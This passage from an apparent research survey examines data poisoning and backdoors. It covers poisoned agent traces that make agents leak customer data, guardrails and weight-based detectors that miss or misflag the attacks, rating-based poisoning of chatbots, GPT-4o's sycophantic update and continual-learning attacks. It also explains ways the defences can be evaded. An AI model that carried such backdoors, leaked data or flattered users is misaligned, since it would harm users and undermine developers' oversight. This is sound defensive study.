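| Qwen3Guard | 0.99% / 0.80% | 0% / 0.2% | 0% / 0% | 0% / 0.4% |
| GPT-OSS-Safeguard | 7.46% / 9.32% | 7.8% / 51.8% | 6.6% / 6.0% | 20.8% / 50.3% |

The guardrails missed nearly all the planted traces, in which the trigger was harmless text and the leak was an ordinary-looking tool call. Sending a customer's address to a server is normal if the server belongs to a courier. Recognising a leak requires knowing what the customer asked for and whether the call served that purpose, but these guardrails mostly check content without that context.

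GPT-OSS-Safeguard failed in a different way, flagging ordinary personal data in about half of the harmless examples, because shopping conversations are full of addresses and card details. It often flagged poisoned traces for the same reason, marking a customer's message instead of the tool output that contained the injection. Boisvert and colleagues required a guardrail to flag the correct turn, so they counted those cases as misses.

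Environment poisoning leaves the injection text in the trace, which should make detection easier. AprielGuard caught 69.3% of the poisoned web steps with no false alarms, but Granite Guardian and Qwen3Guard caught none. Their detection rates on the planted web traces were already only 0.11% and 0.99%, so the drop to zero is little evidence for Boisvert and colleagues' suggestion that the injection had "jailbroken" these two guardrails.

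#### How much poison is left after filtering

Suppose the developer deletes every web step that AprielGuard flags. It caught 69.3% of 1,242, which leaves

1,242 × (1 − 0.693) ≈ 381

poisoned steps. (The paper gives 372, the result of rounding the detection rate up to 70%.) This is well above the 225 steps that had some effect in the direct attack. It is below the 454 that gave 99.1% success, though, so the backdoor might work rarely or almost always. These thresholds also come from a different trigger. Retraining a student on the filtered data would settle the matter.

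On the tool data, GPT-OSS-Safeguard had the highest detection rate of the guardrails, at 20.8%. By the paper's count, filtering with it would leave 158 of 200 poisoned traces, well above the 100 that gave the attack a 97.13% success rate. But that count assumes the developer deletes a trace only when the guardrail flags the correct turn. A real developer doesn't know which turn is correct and would probably delete any flagged trace. The guardrail flags about half of harmless traces. If it also flags about half of the poisoned ones, whether or not at the correct turn, about 100 would remain. The developer would also lose about half of the clean data.

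The arithmetic also assumes that nobody looks at what the filter caught. AprielGuard would flag about 861 steps, all containing the same injection. A developer who read a few of them could search for that text and remove the 381 steps the filter missed. An attacker could prevent this by varying the wording, but Boisvert and colleagues did not test how effectively varied injections train a student model.

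The survey *Security in the Fine-Tuning Lifecycle of Large Language Models* (2026) calls effective defences against this kind of poisoning an open problem. Removing every visible leak might not be enough if the teacher is untrustworthy. In *Subliminal Transfer of Unsafe Behaviors in AI Agent Distillation* (2026), a teacher with an unsafe habit produced traces on harmless tasks that did not call for that habit. Strict keyword filters removed any sign of the habit, but students trained on the remaining data still picked it up, and a language-model auditor did not prevent this.

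### Judging actions while the agent runs

Boisvert and colleagues also placed two guardrails, LlamaFirewall and Granite Guardian, between the trained agent and its environment to stop a task if an observation or action looked malicious. When the agent had been trained on heavily poisoned traces, the attack still succeeded every time on tool tasks. On web tasks, its success rate fell from 100% to about 94% with LlamaFirewall and 95% with Granite Guardian.

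General-purpose models did better as judges on the web tasks. GPT-5 mini caught every malicious action and GPT-5 nano caught 89%, both without false alarms, but the full GPT-5 caught only 29%. On the tool tasks, even the best judge missed many attacks and flagged so much harmless activity that the agent completed far fewer tasks.

The judges' instructions may explain part of the difference. The prompt for the web tasks listed attempts to send data out among the threats to look for, but the prompt for the tool tasks did not, even though data leaks were the attack being tested. It would be worth repeating the tool test with the web prompt, although the judge would still have to distinguish leaks from the many legitimate uses of personal data in customer service.

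Monitoring the probabilities of individual words is unlikely to reveal a backdoor. *BackdoorAgent* (2026) tested a detector of this kind, which works on single answers from chat models, on agents that take many steps. Even when the backdoor controlled the agent, the attack's words were only slightly more probable than others, and the difference was inconsistent across tasks.

### A detector based on the weights

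The last defence in the study looks for the backdoor inside the model. Zhong and Raghunathan (2025), in *Watch the Weights*, subtract the base model's weights from the fine-tuned model's:

ΔW = W(fine-tuned) − W(base)

The method then uses singular value decomposition, which breaks a matrix into directions ordered by size, to find the main directions in which fine-tuning changed each layer's output. While the model runs on ordinary inputs, the detector records the lowest and highest similarity between the model's internal activations and each direction. It flags a new input if any token's similarity falls outside the recorded range, then widens the range to include that value.

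On chat models, the detector caught between 93% and 100% of triggered inputs, with false-positive rates below 1%. On the agents that Boisvert and colleagues trained from backdoored models, it caught 100% of the attacks but also flagged 97% of the harmless tool tasks and all of the harmless web tasks, so it barely distinguished attacks from harmless tasks.

Boisvert and colleagues blame the data used to set the normal range. For the tool agent, they used 1,000 examples from the clean fine-tuning set, mostly general tool calls, so real airline conversations looked abnormal by comparison. For the web agent, they used 10,000 traces from a different collection made in the same environment.

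The detector's mathematics supports this explanation for the web and suggests another problem for tools. If all inputs come from the same source, the n-th input has a 1-in-n chance of setting a new high in a given direction and the same chance of setting a new low. With t directions, the false-positive rate is therefore at most about 2t/n. At the default of 40 directions per layer, a 28-layer model such as Qwen-2.5-7B has 1,120 directions. After 1,000 inputs the bound is 224%, which guarantees nothing. After 10,000 inputs it is about 22%. The false-positive rate on the web was far higher, so the calibration data must have differed from the test data in a way that affected the detector.

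The detector widens its accepted range after every alarm, including the correct ones. If a developer runs it on real tasks until the false alarms die down, and triggered inputs arrive during that period, the detector will come to treat them as normal. The detector also needs a trustworthy base model. If a developer downloads a backdoored model, fine-tunes it and subtracts the downloaded weights, the difference won't contain the backdoor, because both sets of weights contain it.

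A more recent approach checks the update once, before release, instead of checking every input. In *Can an LLM Find a Backdoor by Reading a Model's Weights?* (Bulut, 2026), a script summarised on one page which words a weight change affects most, and a language model compared that page with a short description of the update's intended purpose. The planted backdoor made a small code-writing model send its web requests to a different host. This check flagged 40 of 47 backdoored models and 7 of 320 clean ones (2.2%).

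However, the method found none of 48 backdoored LoRA adapters. A simpler check compared the base model's and the update's predictions on six example tasks and gave the reviewer a list of the words that the update had made more likely. This check found 41 of the 48. Bulut's models had only 270 million parameters, and the attacker did not try to evade either check.

### Weak agents with a way to send data out

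The students in *Malice in Agentland* were small open models from 2024 and not very good agents. The poisoned web students completed about 16% to 17% of their tasks. The attack did not weaken as Qwen models grew from 7 to 32 billion parameters, but this is weak evidence about much more capable agents. Those agents might notice that a data transfer has nothing to do with the task, and might also learn the planted behaviour from fewer examples.

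The agents also had an easy way to leak data. τ-Bench's agent had a tool for sending user data to a web address, and the researchers gave the web agent an extra action that could send any text anywhere. Many companies connect agents to outside services, but a company can restrict the addresses an agent may contact, which would block this leak. Boisvert and colleagues reply that an attacker could choose another action, such as deleting data or emailing it through an approved account. They also demonstrated another kind of attack, which redirects the agent so that it can't do its job.

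The added web action probably made the direct attack easier to spot than it would be in a real company. Murty and colleagues' original agent did not have this action, so presumably none of the clean web steps used it. A developer who counted how often each action appears in the training data would have found several hundred calls to an action that the clean data never uses, all sending users' goals to the same server. These calls would be much harder to notice in the training data of an agent that routinely makes outside calls.

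## Systems that learn from their users' messages and ratings

A system that trains on its users' messages or ratings takes training data from anyone who can open an account, so an attacker doesn't need to pose as a data vendor or own a website that a teacher agent visits. The few recorded attacks on learning systems outside laboratories came through public channels like these, but it is often unclear whether they changed what the system had learned. In experiments, ratings alone have shifted the answers of a small language model, though much less reliably than training examples written by the attacker.

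### Spam filters

The 2008 spam-filter attack mentioned in histories of data poisoning was a laboratory demonstration. In *Exploiting Machine Learning to Subvert Your Spam Filter*, Nelson, Barreno and colleagues used a public collection of emails to attack SpamBayes, a filter with over 700,000 downloads. They assumed that an organisation retrains the filter regularly, perhaps every week, on all the mail it receives. The attacker only sends emails, which the organisation correctly labels as spam, and training on them with that label damages the filter.

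SpamBayes scores each word from 0 (typical of legitimate mail) to 1 (typical of spam). Leaving out a small adjustment for rare words, the score is

score = s / (s + h)

where s is the share of spam emails that contain the word and h is the share of legitimate emails that do. Take a filter trained on 5,000 emails of each kind, and a word that appears in one spam email and ten legitimate ones. Its score is 0.09. If 101 attack emails then arrive that all contain the word, s rises from 0.02% to 2% and the score jumps to 0.91. One attack email can hold tens of thousands of words, so it raises all their scores at once.

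In the experiments, 101 attack emails in a training set of about 10,000 made SpamBayes misclassify 36% of legitimate mail. The most effective practical version used 90,000 common words from online discussion groups, including slang and misspellings that a dictionary lacks. It would have been conspicuous, because at 204 emails the attack contained about 6.4 times as many words as all the ordinary mail combined.

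Nelson and colleagues also tried a quieter attack, in which a company bidding for a contract wants the customer's filter to block a rival's bid. The attacker sends spam containing words that the rival's email will probably use. With 300 attack emails and an inbox of 5,000, guessing 30% of the words was enough to change how the filter classified the target email in 60% of cases. (The paper describes 300 emails as 16% of the original training set, but 300 is 6% of 5,000.)

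One defence they tested trains a small filter with and without each new email and rejects any email that makes the filter noticeably worse. It caught every email in the first attack and flagged none of 120 ordinary spam messages. It failed against the quieter attack because that attack targets a future email, which isn't in the test data. Developers' tests for a backdoor can miss it for the same reason.

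According to *Attacks against machine learning* (Bursztein, 2018), some of the most advanced spam groups tried to train Gmail's filter to let spam through by regularly reporting huge amounts of it as "not spam". Google saw at least four large attempts between late November 2017 and early 2018. Bursztein, who worked on the problem at Google, doesn't say whether any succeeded. Gmail combined several classifiers with a system that tracks senders' reputations, so shifting one classifier would not necessarily have let the spam through.

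Another case involved a public service for sharing samples of malicious software. PromptRiskDB, which reproduces entries from a catalogue of attacks on AI kept by the US research organisation MITRE, lists it under 2020. Someone used a tool to generate many variants of one ransomware program and uploaded them within a short time, which took no more access than pressing a feedback button. Some of the variants didn't run but still counted as members of the same ransomware family.

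### Did Tay learn the abuse?

Microsoft released Tay, a chatbot that imitated a young American woman, on Twitter on 23 March 2016. Tay soon denied the Holocaust and insulted a female game developer, and Microsoft took it offline after about 16 hours. Many accounts treat this as the classic case of users poisoning a language system, and Microsoft's first statement encouraged that reading: "As it learns, some of its responses are inappropriate" (quoted in Ingram, 2016).

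However, Tay would also repeat any sentence on request. A news report in the AI Incident Database, based on a search of Tay's more than 96,000 tweets, found that many of the worst were copies of what users had just dictated. *Repeat After Me* (flyingpenguin, 2016), a security writer's analysis of tens of thousands of the tweets, concluded that dictation was almost always the cause. It also cites Russell Thomas, then a doctoral student, who traced the repeating function to hand-written rules in an open-source chatbot library. If he was right, those tweets involved no learning and are more like prompt injection than data poisoning.

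Tay also posted a few tweets that no user had dictated. In the best-known example, a user asked whether the comedian Ricky Gervais was an atheist, and Tay replied that Gervais had learned totalitarianism from Hitler. Tay may have picked this up from users' messages, but it could also have come from material Tay learned before its release, since Microsoft had said that Tay's replies drew on public data.

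According to MITRE's account, as given by PromptRiskDB, users skewed Tay's data by having it repeat abuse, and Tay then used such language unprompted with innocent users. Microsoft later blamed a coordinated effort to abuse Tay's "commenting skills", eWEEK reported, but that wording could describe either repetition or learning. Tay's learning is not well documented, unlike its repetition, and settling the question would take Microsoft's records of how the model changed over those 16 hours, which none of these accounts had.

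### No confirmed case in a language-model agent

As of early December 2026, there seems to be no publicly confirmed case of an attacker poisoning a deployed language-model agent through its training data. However, people are trying to poison language models more generally. AdNews' *Poison groups are ‘lobotomising’ AI systems* (2026) describes a Reddit community that was created in January, had 46,000 followers by August, and discusses how to feed false information to AI companies' data collectors. TechRadar's *The 'poison AI' movement wants to corrupt ChatGPT and Gemini* covers the same kind of activism.

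AdNews reports one success, in which DuckDuckGo's AI search summary stated that Donald Trump had died of rabies. This doesn't show that anyone had poisoned a model's training, because search summaries usually draw on pages retrieved at the time of the query, and an unpoisoned model can repeat a false page.

The lack of confirmed cases is only modest evidence that such attacks are rare. A working backdoor stays hidden by design, and a company that found one might have little reason to announce it. Spammers, by contrast, left a pattern of mass reports that Google could see even if the reports had no effect.

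### Why an upvote can teach a false answer

In *LLM Hypnosis*, Hillel, Bhagwat and colleagues (2025) studied an attacker who is an ordinary chatbot user. The attacker can write prompts and give the model's answers a thumbs up or thumbs down, but can't write the answers. The developer later trains the model on everyone's ratings. The attacker wants the model to give a chosen false or insecure answer when other people ask a normal question.

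Most of the experiments used a training method called KTO (Kahneman-Tversky optimisation), which learns from single ratings. For an answer y to a prompt x, let

r = log( π(y | x) / π₀(y | x) )

where π is the model during training and π₀ is the model as it was before. The value of r is zero at the start and rises as the model becomes more likely to give that answer. The loss for one rating is

loss = 1 − σ( f × β × (r − z) )

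Here f is +1 for a thumbs up and −1 for a thumbs down, and σ is an S-shaped function that rises from 0 to 1. The term z measures how far the model has drifted overall from its starting point on that prompt, and β is a constant, set to 0.1 in the study. After a thumbs up, the loss falls as r rises, so training makes the answer more likely whether or not it is true.

The attacker can only reward an answer that the model actually gives. Suppose a prompt leaves the model with two possible answers, and it gives the false one with probability p. An upvote raises the model's preference for the false answer by an amount roughly proportional to 1 − p, since an answer that is already certain can't become more likely. But the attacker gets to upvote it in only a share p of attempts. The average effect of an attempt is therefore proportional to

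p × (1 − p)

which is 0.25 when p is 0.5, 0.09 when p is 0.1, and about 0.01 when p is 0.99. Downvoting the true answer whenever it appears doubles the effect but leaves the best value of p at one half. This simple calculation agrees with the strategy in the paper, which is to use prompts that make the model about equally likely to give either answer.

Getting a model into this state is not hard. GPT-5 gave the attacker's answer in 43% of trials, and the open model Qwen 2.5 7B in about 47%. Zephyr-7B, an older open model, followed instructions less closely and included the attacker's text 68% of the time. GPT-5 was used only in this step and was not trained on the results.

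The attacker can put the false claim in the prompt, and so also largely decides the wording. Every chatbot lets its users write prompts, which removes much of the limit an attacker would face if they could only rate answers.

The effect also carries over to people who never use the attacker's prompts, which is harder to explain. Hillel and colleagues suggest that when an ordinary question appears inside the attacker's prompt, training teaches the model to link the question itself with the false answer. In their results, the attack worked better when the prompt included the question, which gives this explanation some support.

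### What ratings achieved without other access

The standard experiment fine-tuned Zephyr-7B with a LoRA adapter on 2,000 rated answers. The attacker supplied 200 of these (10%), and the rest came from a public dataset of ordinary preferences. The false claims were about invented animals or financial news, such as a sudden fall in the stock market. The insecure code switched off a check that a program is talking to the right server.

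For comparison, Hillel and colleagues also tested an attacker with privileged access, who could put the normal question, the false answer and a thumbs up directly into the training set. In the multiple-choice tests, the model had to choose between a true or safe option and the attacker's.

| Planted content and test | Without the attack | Privileged access | Prompts and ratings only |
|---|---|---|---|
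| Invented animals, multiple choice | 5% | 97% | 51–65% |
| False claims, open question | Not given | 93% | No clear effect at the standard size |
| False financial news, multiple choice | 34% | Not given | 80.7% |
| Insecure code, multiple choice | Not given | Not given | 53% |
| Insecure code, open request | Not given | Not given | 60% |

When the attacker had privileged access, the model's score on a short test of general knowledge fell only from 63.2% to 62.9%. The score stayed around 60% when the attacker used only ratings to plant the invented animals. A developer who checked only general ability would not have noticed either attack.

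In the multiple-choice tests for ratings, a model that picked between the two options at random would choose the false one half of the time. A result of 51% therefore means that the model no longer strongly favored the true option, not that it learned to treat the animal as real. The 65% result, which came from prompts that included the question, and the 80.7% for financial news are more convincing. The code results have no published baseline, so the size of the change is unknown, but any coding assistant that gave insecure answers to 60% of open requests would have a serious problem.

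When the researchers asked the model about an invented animal or a news event without giving it answers to choose from, the attack mostly failed. After training on 1,000 to 5,000 examples, up to 40% of them poisoned, the model went back to its normal answers. In a preliminary run where half of the 10,000 examples were poisoned, it gave the false answer 16% of the time. The abstract's claim that ratings can inject new facts therefore holds mainly when the model chooses between options someone else has written.

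The gap between this failure and the 93% with privileged access shows how much the kind of access matters. In both cases the model trained on false answers marked as good. With privileged access, those answers followed the same plain questions that users would later ask. But the ratings-only attacker's examples all came with an unusual prompt, so much of what the model learned probably applied only to that prompt.

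Insecure code was easier to plant than the invented animal. Hillel and colleagues suggest, plausibly, that this is because the model could already write both secure and insecure code, so the ratings only had to shift its preference, whereas the animal contradicted what it would otherwise say. If so, ratings are better suited to promoting bad behavior the model is already capable of than to teaching it something new.

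They repeated the test with invented animals using DPO (direct preference optimisation), a common method that learns from pairs of answers. Its loss is

loss = −log σ( β × (r_preferred − r_rejected) )

so it also rewards the model for moving towards whatever the user preferred. The paper calls the results comparable to KTO's, but they were much weaker. The figure for multiple choice was 11%, which could mean either the final rate or the increase, and 5% of answers to open questions were false. The paper doesn't explain the difference. A developer's choice of training method may therefore matter a good deal.

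The experiments also don't fully support the word "persistent" in the abstract, because the study ends after one training run. A real provider would keep collecting feedback, and users who saw a false answer might vote it down. The researchers tested no defences, and their training sets simulated a user's rating history rather than using data from a running service.

The study used only chatbots that answered in text, so it provides no direct evidence about agents' actions. The insecure code is the closest case. Cursor rewards its Composer agent partly according to whether users keep its edits, and a dishonest user could ask for insecure code in a private project and keep it. It is not known whether this would affect the code Composer writes for other people.

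### One user among millions

ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users in April 2025, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*. One person's dishonest ratings would seem likely to have little effect among so many honest ones.

Hillel and colleagues tested this objection on a small scale by varying the amounts of poisoned and ordinary feedback separately. With 100 poisoned ratings among 10,000 ordinary ones, the model chose the false financial news 73% of the time, compared with 34% without poison. They explain that ordinary feedback is mostly about other subjects, so it doesn't cancel the attacker's. The number of poisoned examples seemed to matter more than their share, as with backdoors planted by supervised fine-tuning.

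The result might hold at a provider's scale, but no experiment has tested this. If a provider trained on ten million ratings (an invented figure), the attacker's 100 ratings would make up 0.001% of the data, about a thousandth of the 1% share in the experiment.

In a larger experiment, *Best-of-Venom* (Baumgärtner, Gao and colleagues, 2024) added 3,500 poisoned pairs, again about 1%, to a collection of about 349,000 preference pairs built from Reddit votes. The aim was to make a model praise or criticise a chosen company or group. This attack needed more access, since the attacker supplied text for the pairs as well as choosing the winners. It also used far more than a hundred poisoned ratings, so the study doesn't show what a tiny share would do.

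The study does show how poisoned ratings can act through a reward model. After training on the poisoned Reddit data, the reward model preferred the attacker's kind of answer over people's original choice about 90% of the time, up from about 65%. On a smaller dataset with 4.6% poison, the figure rose from 22% to 88%. Its accuracy on ordinary pairs of answers stayed the same in both cases. Baumgärtner and colleagues then trained a language model on the answers the reward model scored highest, and one round doubled the frequency of the answers the attacker wanted in most experiments. A reward model can spread the attacker's preference because it scores every new answer the language model produces, including answers to prompts the attacker never saw.

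Rando and Tramèr's attack needed more poison, about 5%, presumably because it was meant to create a trigger that would work on any request, while these attackers wanted to instill only one false claim, one coding habit or one opinion.

The attack would be harder on a real service than in the laboratory. The ordinary feedback in Hillel and colleagues' experiments came from a general dataset, which probably contained little or nothing about the false claims. On a popular subject such as the stock market, thousands of honest users would also be rating answers, and their votes would oppose the attacker's. An obscure subject lacks this protection, so the number of honest ratings on the attacker's chosen topic probably matters more than the total.

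Providers may also train on only a sample of the ratings they collect. If a provider used one rating in a hundred, an attacker would have to submit about 10,000 to get 100 into the training set. A provider can weigh users' ratings against other signals, such as whether an answer is correct.

An attacker can act through many accounts. Bursztein describes busy black markets in accounts and internet addresses, which grew partly because companies limit what each account can do. The groups that attacked Gmail's filter could already submit false reports on a large scale. Limits on each contributor help only to the extent that a provider can tell real people from purchased accounts.

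### When honest ratings changed ChatGPT

User ratings have helped change the behaviour of a widely used model without any attacker. On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then a main model in ChatGPT, that made it excessively agreeable. It flattered users, validated their doubts, encouraged their anger and urged them to act on impulse. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the update added a reward based on users' thumbs up and thumbs down. Users sometimes prefer agreeable answers, and the company believes that this reward and the update's other changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had kept flattery in check.

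The ratings may not have been the only cause, because the same update also changed how the model used memory and fresher data. OpenAI thinks each change may have contributed, although each had looked beneficial by itself. It did not publish an experiment that separated their effects. OpenAI had first given a simpler explanation, that it had focused too much on short-term feedback.

This also differed from a poisoning attack. Large numbers of honest users pushed the model in roughly the same direction, so nothing diluted their influence, whereas a lone attacker pushes in a direction that nobody else does. The episode shows that ratings can influence a released model's behaviour, but not how many dishonest ratings it would take.

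The incident is better evidence about whether a provider would notice poisoned feedback. The update passed OpenAI's automated tests, none of which measured sycophancy. A small group of users who tried it seemed to like it, but OpenAI judged that trial partly by thumbs up and thumbs down, the same kind of signal used in the training. A test that relies on the same signal as the training is likely to miss problems caused by that signal. Some expert testers said the model felt slightly off, but OpenAI released it because the results of the automated tests and the user trial were good.

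OpenAI recognised the problem within about two days and began restoring the previous version on 28 April, which took around 24 hours. It could act quickly because the change affected all kinds of conversations and the company still had the old model. A false claim about one obscure subject, or insecure code in one type of program, would affect few conversations and might go unnoticed through many later updates.

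## Image classifiers trained on one task after another

A developer who keeps updating a model needs to check that each update hasn't damaged what the model learned earlier. This is hard if storage limits or privacy rules prevent the developer from keeping the earlier data. Han, Choi and colleagues (2022) point out in *Data Poisoning Attack Aiming the Vulnerability of Continual Learning* that the developer may then be able to measure accuracy only on the current data. An attacker can exploit this by supplying new data that the model learns well but that ruins its performance on an older task.

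Every update is also a new chance to add poison, which can make up far more of one update than of a full training set. In *Addressing the Devastating Effects of Single-Task Data Poisoning in Exemplar-Free Continual Learning*, Pawlak, Twardowski and colleagues (2025) consider a developer who collects data from several providers. One provider is unlikely to supply most of a large dataset, but might well supply all the data for one small update. Many standard defences don't suit this case because they assume that poison is a small fraction of the data.

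Most of the research uses small neural networks that sort small pictures into classes. Researchers split a standard image collection into tasks and train a network on them one after another. In Split CIFAR-10, for example, the network learns to recognise planes and cars, then birds and cats, and so on through five pairs of classes.

### Elastic Weight Consolidation

Some continual-learning methods keep no old data and instead limit how far the weights can move. A well-known example is Elastic Weight Consolidation (EWC). Kirkpatrick, Pascanu and colleagues (2016), in *Overcoming catastrophic forgetting in neural networks*, started from the observation that many settings of a large network's weights perform a task equally well. A good solution to a new task B therefore probably exists close to the old solution to task A. To keep the network near it, they add a penalty to the loss:

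L(θ) = L_B(θ) + the sum over all weights i of (λ/2) × Fᵢ × (θᵢ − θ\*ᵢ)²

L_B is the loss on the new task, θ\*ᵢ is the value of weight i after task A, and λ sets how much the old task counts. Fᵢ comes from the Fisher information matrix and measures how much task A depends on weight i. Near the old solution it equals the second derivative of task A's loss, so changing a weight with a large Fᵢ raises that loss sharply. Kirkpatrick and colleagues compare the penalty to a spring that pulls each weight back to its old value, with stiffer springs on more important weights. In their tests on handwritten digits, ordinary training soon overwrote the old tasks, and penalizing changes to all weights equally left the network too little capacity to learn new ones. EWC allowed the network to learn new tasks and retain the old ones.

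A poisoned task can still move an important weight. Suppose a model has two weights, both 0 after task A, with F₁ = 9, F₂ = 1 and λ = 1. A clean new task needs the second weight to be near 2 and doesn't involve the first:

L_B = ½ × (θ₂ − 2)²

With the penalty added, the total is lowest at θ₁ = 0 and θ₂ = 1. Task A's loss rises by ½ × 1 × 1² = 0.5. Now suppose an attacker's data adds a term that pulls on the first weight:

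L_B = ½ × (θ₂ − 2)² + (9/2) × (θ₁ − 2)²

The lowest point moves to θ₁ = 1 and θ₂ = 1, and task A's loss rises by ½ × (9 × 1² + 1 × 1²) = 5, ten times as much. The penalty halves the distance the first weight moves, but it works the same way whether the pull is malicious or legitimate. Raising λ to 9 would hold both weights at 0.2 and limit the rise in task A's loss to 0.2, but the second weight would then move only a tenth of the way to its best value for the clean task.

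The same penalty protects whatever the model learned from a poisoned task. With more than two tasks, it may protect some too much. Huszár (2017), in *On Quadratic Penalties in Elastic Weight Consolidation*, showed that EWC's penalties are not well justified in that case and might count data from earlier tasks twice.

### Making a model forget a chosen task

Two early studies presented attacks that make a model forget one specific task. In Han and colleagues' attack, the attacker has the data from every task and a copy of the current model, and adds noise to the new task's images. The noise is optimised to raise the model's error on the target task after the update without changing its answers on the other tasks.

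The test used five tasks made from handwritten digits, with the pixels shuffled differently in each. With EWC and no attack, the final model's accuracy on task 1 was 90.3%. The attack lowered it to 60.1%, while accuracy on the other four tasks stayed between 93% and 97%. Random noise lowered task 1 accuracy only to 86.6%. The attack's effect was less clear when each task consisted of two different digits, partly because EWC's accuracy on task 1 was only 43% without the attack.

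The attack in *PACOL* (Liu and Ditzler, 2023) needed much less poison. The attacker poisons 1% to 5% of the data in the last two of five tasks to make the model forget the first. A crude version inserts pictures from the first task with false labels. PACOL, their own method, keeps the correct labels and slightly changes pictures from the new tasks so that they produce nearly the same gradient as the mislabelled old pictures would. VIBMA, the attack on phone agents, also matches gradients.

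The table shows accuracy on task 1 after the models were trained on all five tasks. The models used generative replay, in which a second network produces imitations of data from earlier tasks for the model to train on.

| Dataset | Poison rate | No attack | False labels | PACOL, with a copy of the model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rotated digits | 5% | 93.3% | 16.5% | 83.4% |
| Pairs of digits | 5% | 87.1% | 4.3% | 65.7% |
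| Colour photographs (Split CIFAR-10) | 3% | 78.3% | 71.9% | 76.3% |

Replay of this kind doesn't guarantee that old knowledge survives. An attacker who had some sample data from task 1, but didn't know the model's weights or design, still lowered accuracy on pairs of digits to 63.7%. However, PACOL barely affected accuracy on the photographs, the most realistic of these tests.

False labels do more damage than PACOL but are easier to filter out. At the most generous setting Liu and Ditzler tried, a simple outlier filter caught 98% of the mislabelled digits but only 8% of PACOL's poisoned digits.

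### Poisoning a single task

Pawlak and colleagues study an attacker who knows far less. This attacker supplies the data for one task, has no copy of the model and knows nothing about the earlier or later tasks. The attack degrades the pictures with standard image corruptions, such as blur, noise, low contrast, pixelation or heavy JPEG compression, and leaves the labels correct.

The uniform attack applies the same corruption to every picture in the task, while the bait attack applies it to only half of the classes. For example, if the cat pictures are blurry and the dog pictures are sharp, the network can learn to detect blur instead of cats.

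The main tests used Learning without Forgetting (LwF), which trains the updated model to keep giving the old model's answers on the new pictures. CIFAR-100 and Tiny ImageNet are larger collections, with 100 and 200 classes. The rows without an attack give accuracy after all tasks, and the other rows give the change in percentage points when the attacker blurs pictures in one task in the middle of the sequence.

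| Dataset and attack | Earlier tasks | Poisoned task | Later tasks | All tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, no attack | 62.3% | 50.2% | 63.9% | 60.5% |
| Uniform | −3.2 | −10.3 | +1.5 | −2.7 |
| Bait | −18.5 | −8.3 | −13.7 | −14.5 |
| CIFAR-100, no attack | 30.6% | 61.7% | 69.7% | 48.8% |
| Uniform | about −13 | −16.2 | −1.1 | −9.7 |
| Bait | −7.1 | −17.4 | −7.4 | −8.9 |
| Tiny ImageNet, no attack | 23.0% | 47.3% | 65.9% | 41.3% |
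| Uniform | −10.5 | −24.0 | −7.3 | −11.6 |
| Bait | −5.5 | −13.4 | −3.9 | −6.2 |

The damage to other tasks comes from training on the poisoned task by itself. When Pawlak and colleagues blurred the same pictures but trained a network on all of CIFAR-10 at once, its accuracy on the other classes did not fall.

They describe the bait attack as the stronger one, which is true for CIFAR-10 but not for Tiny ImageNet. They suggest that the attack harms later learning because the network has learned to rely on a false cue. The results for EWC are less informative because it reached only 18.2% accuracy on CIFAR-10 without any attack, and on CIFAR-100 the attacks lowered its overall accuracy by only one to three points.

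Making LwF's protection of old knowledge ten times as strong reduced the bait attack's damage to later tasks from 12.6 points to 7.4, but increased its damage to earlier tasks from 3.1 to 7.1. The damage to earlier tasks probably rose because the model had retained more that it could lose.

The developer might not notice the attack during the update. They would normally test the model on some of the new pictures, held back from training, but those come from the same provider and have the same blur, so the model does reasonably well on them. Only a test with data from another source would show its much lower accuracy on clean pictures.

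#### What the attacker still needs

The attacker has to corrupt nearly the whole task. Corrupting 80% of the pictures in half of the classes did much less damage than corrupting all of them, because a minority of sharp pictures seems to be enough to teach the network what the classes look like. A backdoor, by contrast, can work with a few dozen examples.

The attack also harmed only the poisoned task when a replay store held 2,000 clean pictures from earlier tasks. Pawlak and colleagues say it is unrealistic to guarantee that the store is clean, since a real attacker might have poisoned earlier tasks too.

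Kluss and Bunzel (2026), in *Catastrophic Learning*, show that replaying stored examples can fail against a different kind of poison. Their attacker gives one task's pictures a label from a later task, such as labelling every handwritten 2 as a 9 before the network has seen any nines. On digits, this lowered accuracy on the later task by up to 62 points despite the replay. The attacker must control a whole task and know a future label, and anyone who looked at the pictures would see that the labels were false. Subtler attacks, which altered one task's pixels to disrupt the next, had inconsistent effects and sometimes made the later task easier to learn.

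#### Detecting a poisoned task and rolling back

Pawlak and colleagues propose a defence in which the developer saves the weights before each task, trains on the task, and then tests whether it was poisoned. If it was, the developer restores the saved weights and skips the task.

The test compares the network's internal activations before and after training. The developer trains several times on a trusted early task and records how quickly the changes add up from layer to layer. The test flags a later task as poisoned if its changes add up faster than in any of those runs. It detected 80% of uniform attacks and 60% of bait attacks, with a false-positive rate of 2.2% in the bait experiment. Lowering the threshold slightly raised the detection rates to 85% and 70%.

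The paper describes the test set as 92% clean tasks and 8% poisoned ones, but the percentages it reports fit 45 clean tasks and 20 poisoned ones. If so, the false-positive rate of 2.2% comes from a single wrongly flagged task and is very uncertain. Even if the rate is accurate, it would be a problem for a developer who rarely faces attacks. If one update in a hundred were poisoned, the detector would wrongly flag about two clean updates in every hundred and miss a bait attack 40% of the time. With each false alarm, the developer would also lose everything the model had learned from that task.

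Another difficulty with judging an update by how much it changes the model is that a large change may mean either that the new data is poisoned or that clean data is correcting the damage from an earlier attack, as Hu and Duan (2026) explain in *Theory of Continual Learning Against Data Poisoning Attacks*. Their check compares two consecutive updates in a way that cancels out the influence of everything before them. They prove that, for methods that penalise changes to the weights, this check lets learning converge as long as the attacker poisons only a fixed number of tasks, however badly.

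They also prove that if the attacker can poison a constant share of all tasks with consistently shifted data, then in some cases no method of this type guarantees convergence, because the shift looks just like a real change in the world. Both proofs concern attacks that make a model worse in general, so they don't cover backdoors.

### Backdoors that outlast later tasks

Forgetting should help the developer against a backdoor, since later training on clean data can overwrite it. Guo, Kumar and Tourani (2024) tested this in *Persistent Backdoor Attacks in Continual Learning* by planting BadNets and two newer backdoors in the first of Split CIFAR-10's five tasks. They illustrate the result with a picture of a dog that contains the trigger. At first the network relied mainly on the trigger and classified the picture as a cat, but after a few more tasks it relied on the dog's face and classified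 the picture correctly.

They conclude that existing backdoors fail after two or three new tasks, but their averages suggest a slower decline. With LwF, the three backdoors had average success rates of 73% to 75% across all five tasks. If the backdoors had stopped working completely after the third task, these averages could not have exceeded 60%.

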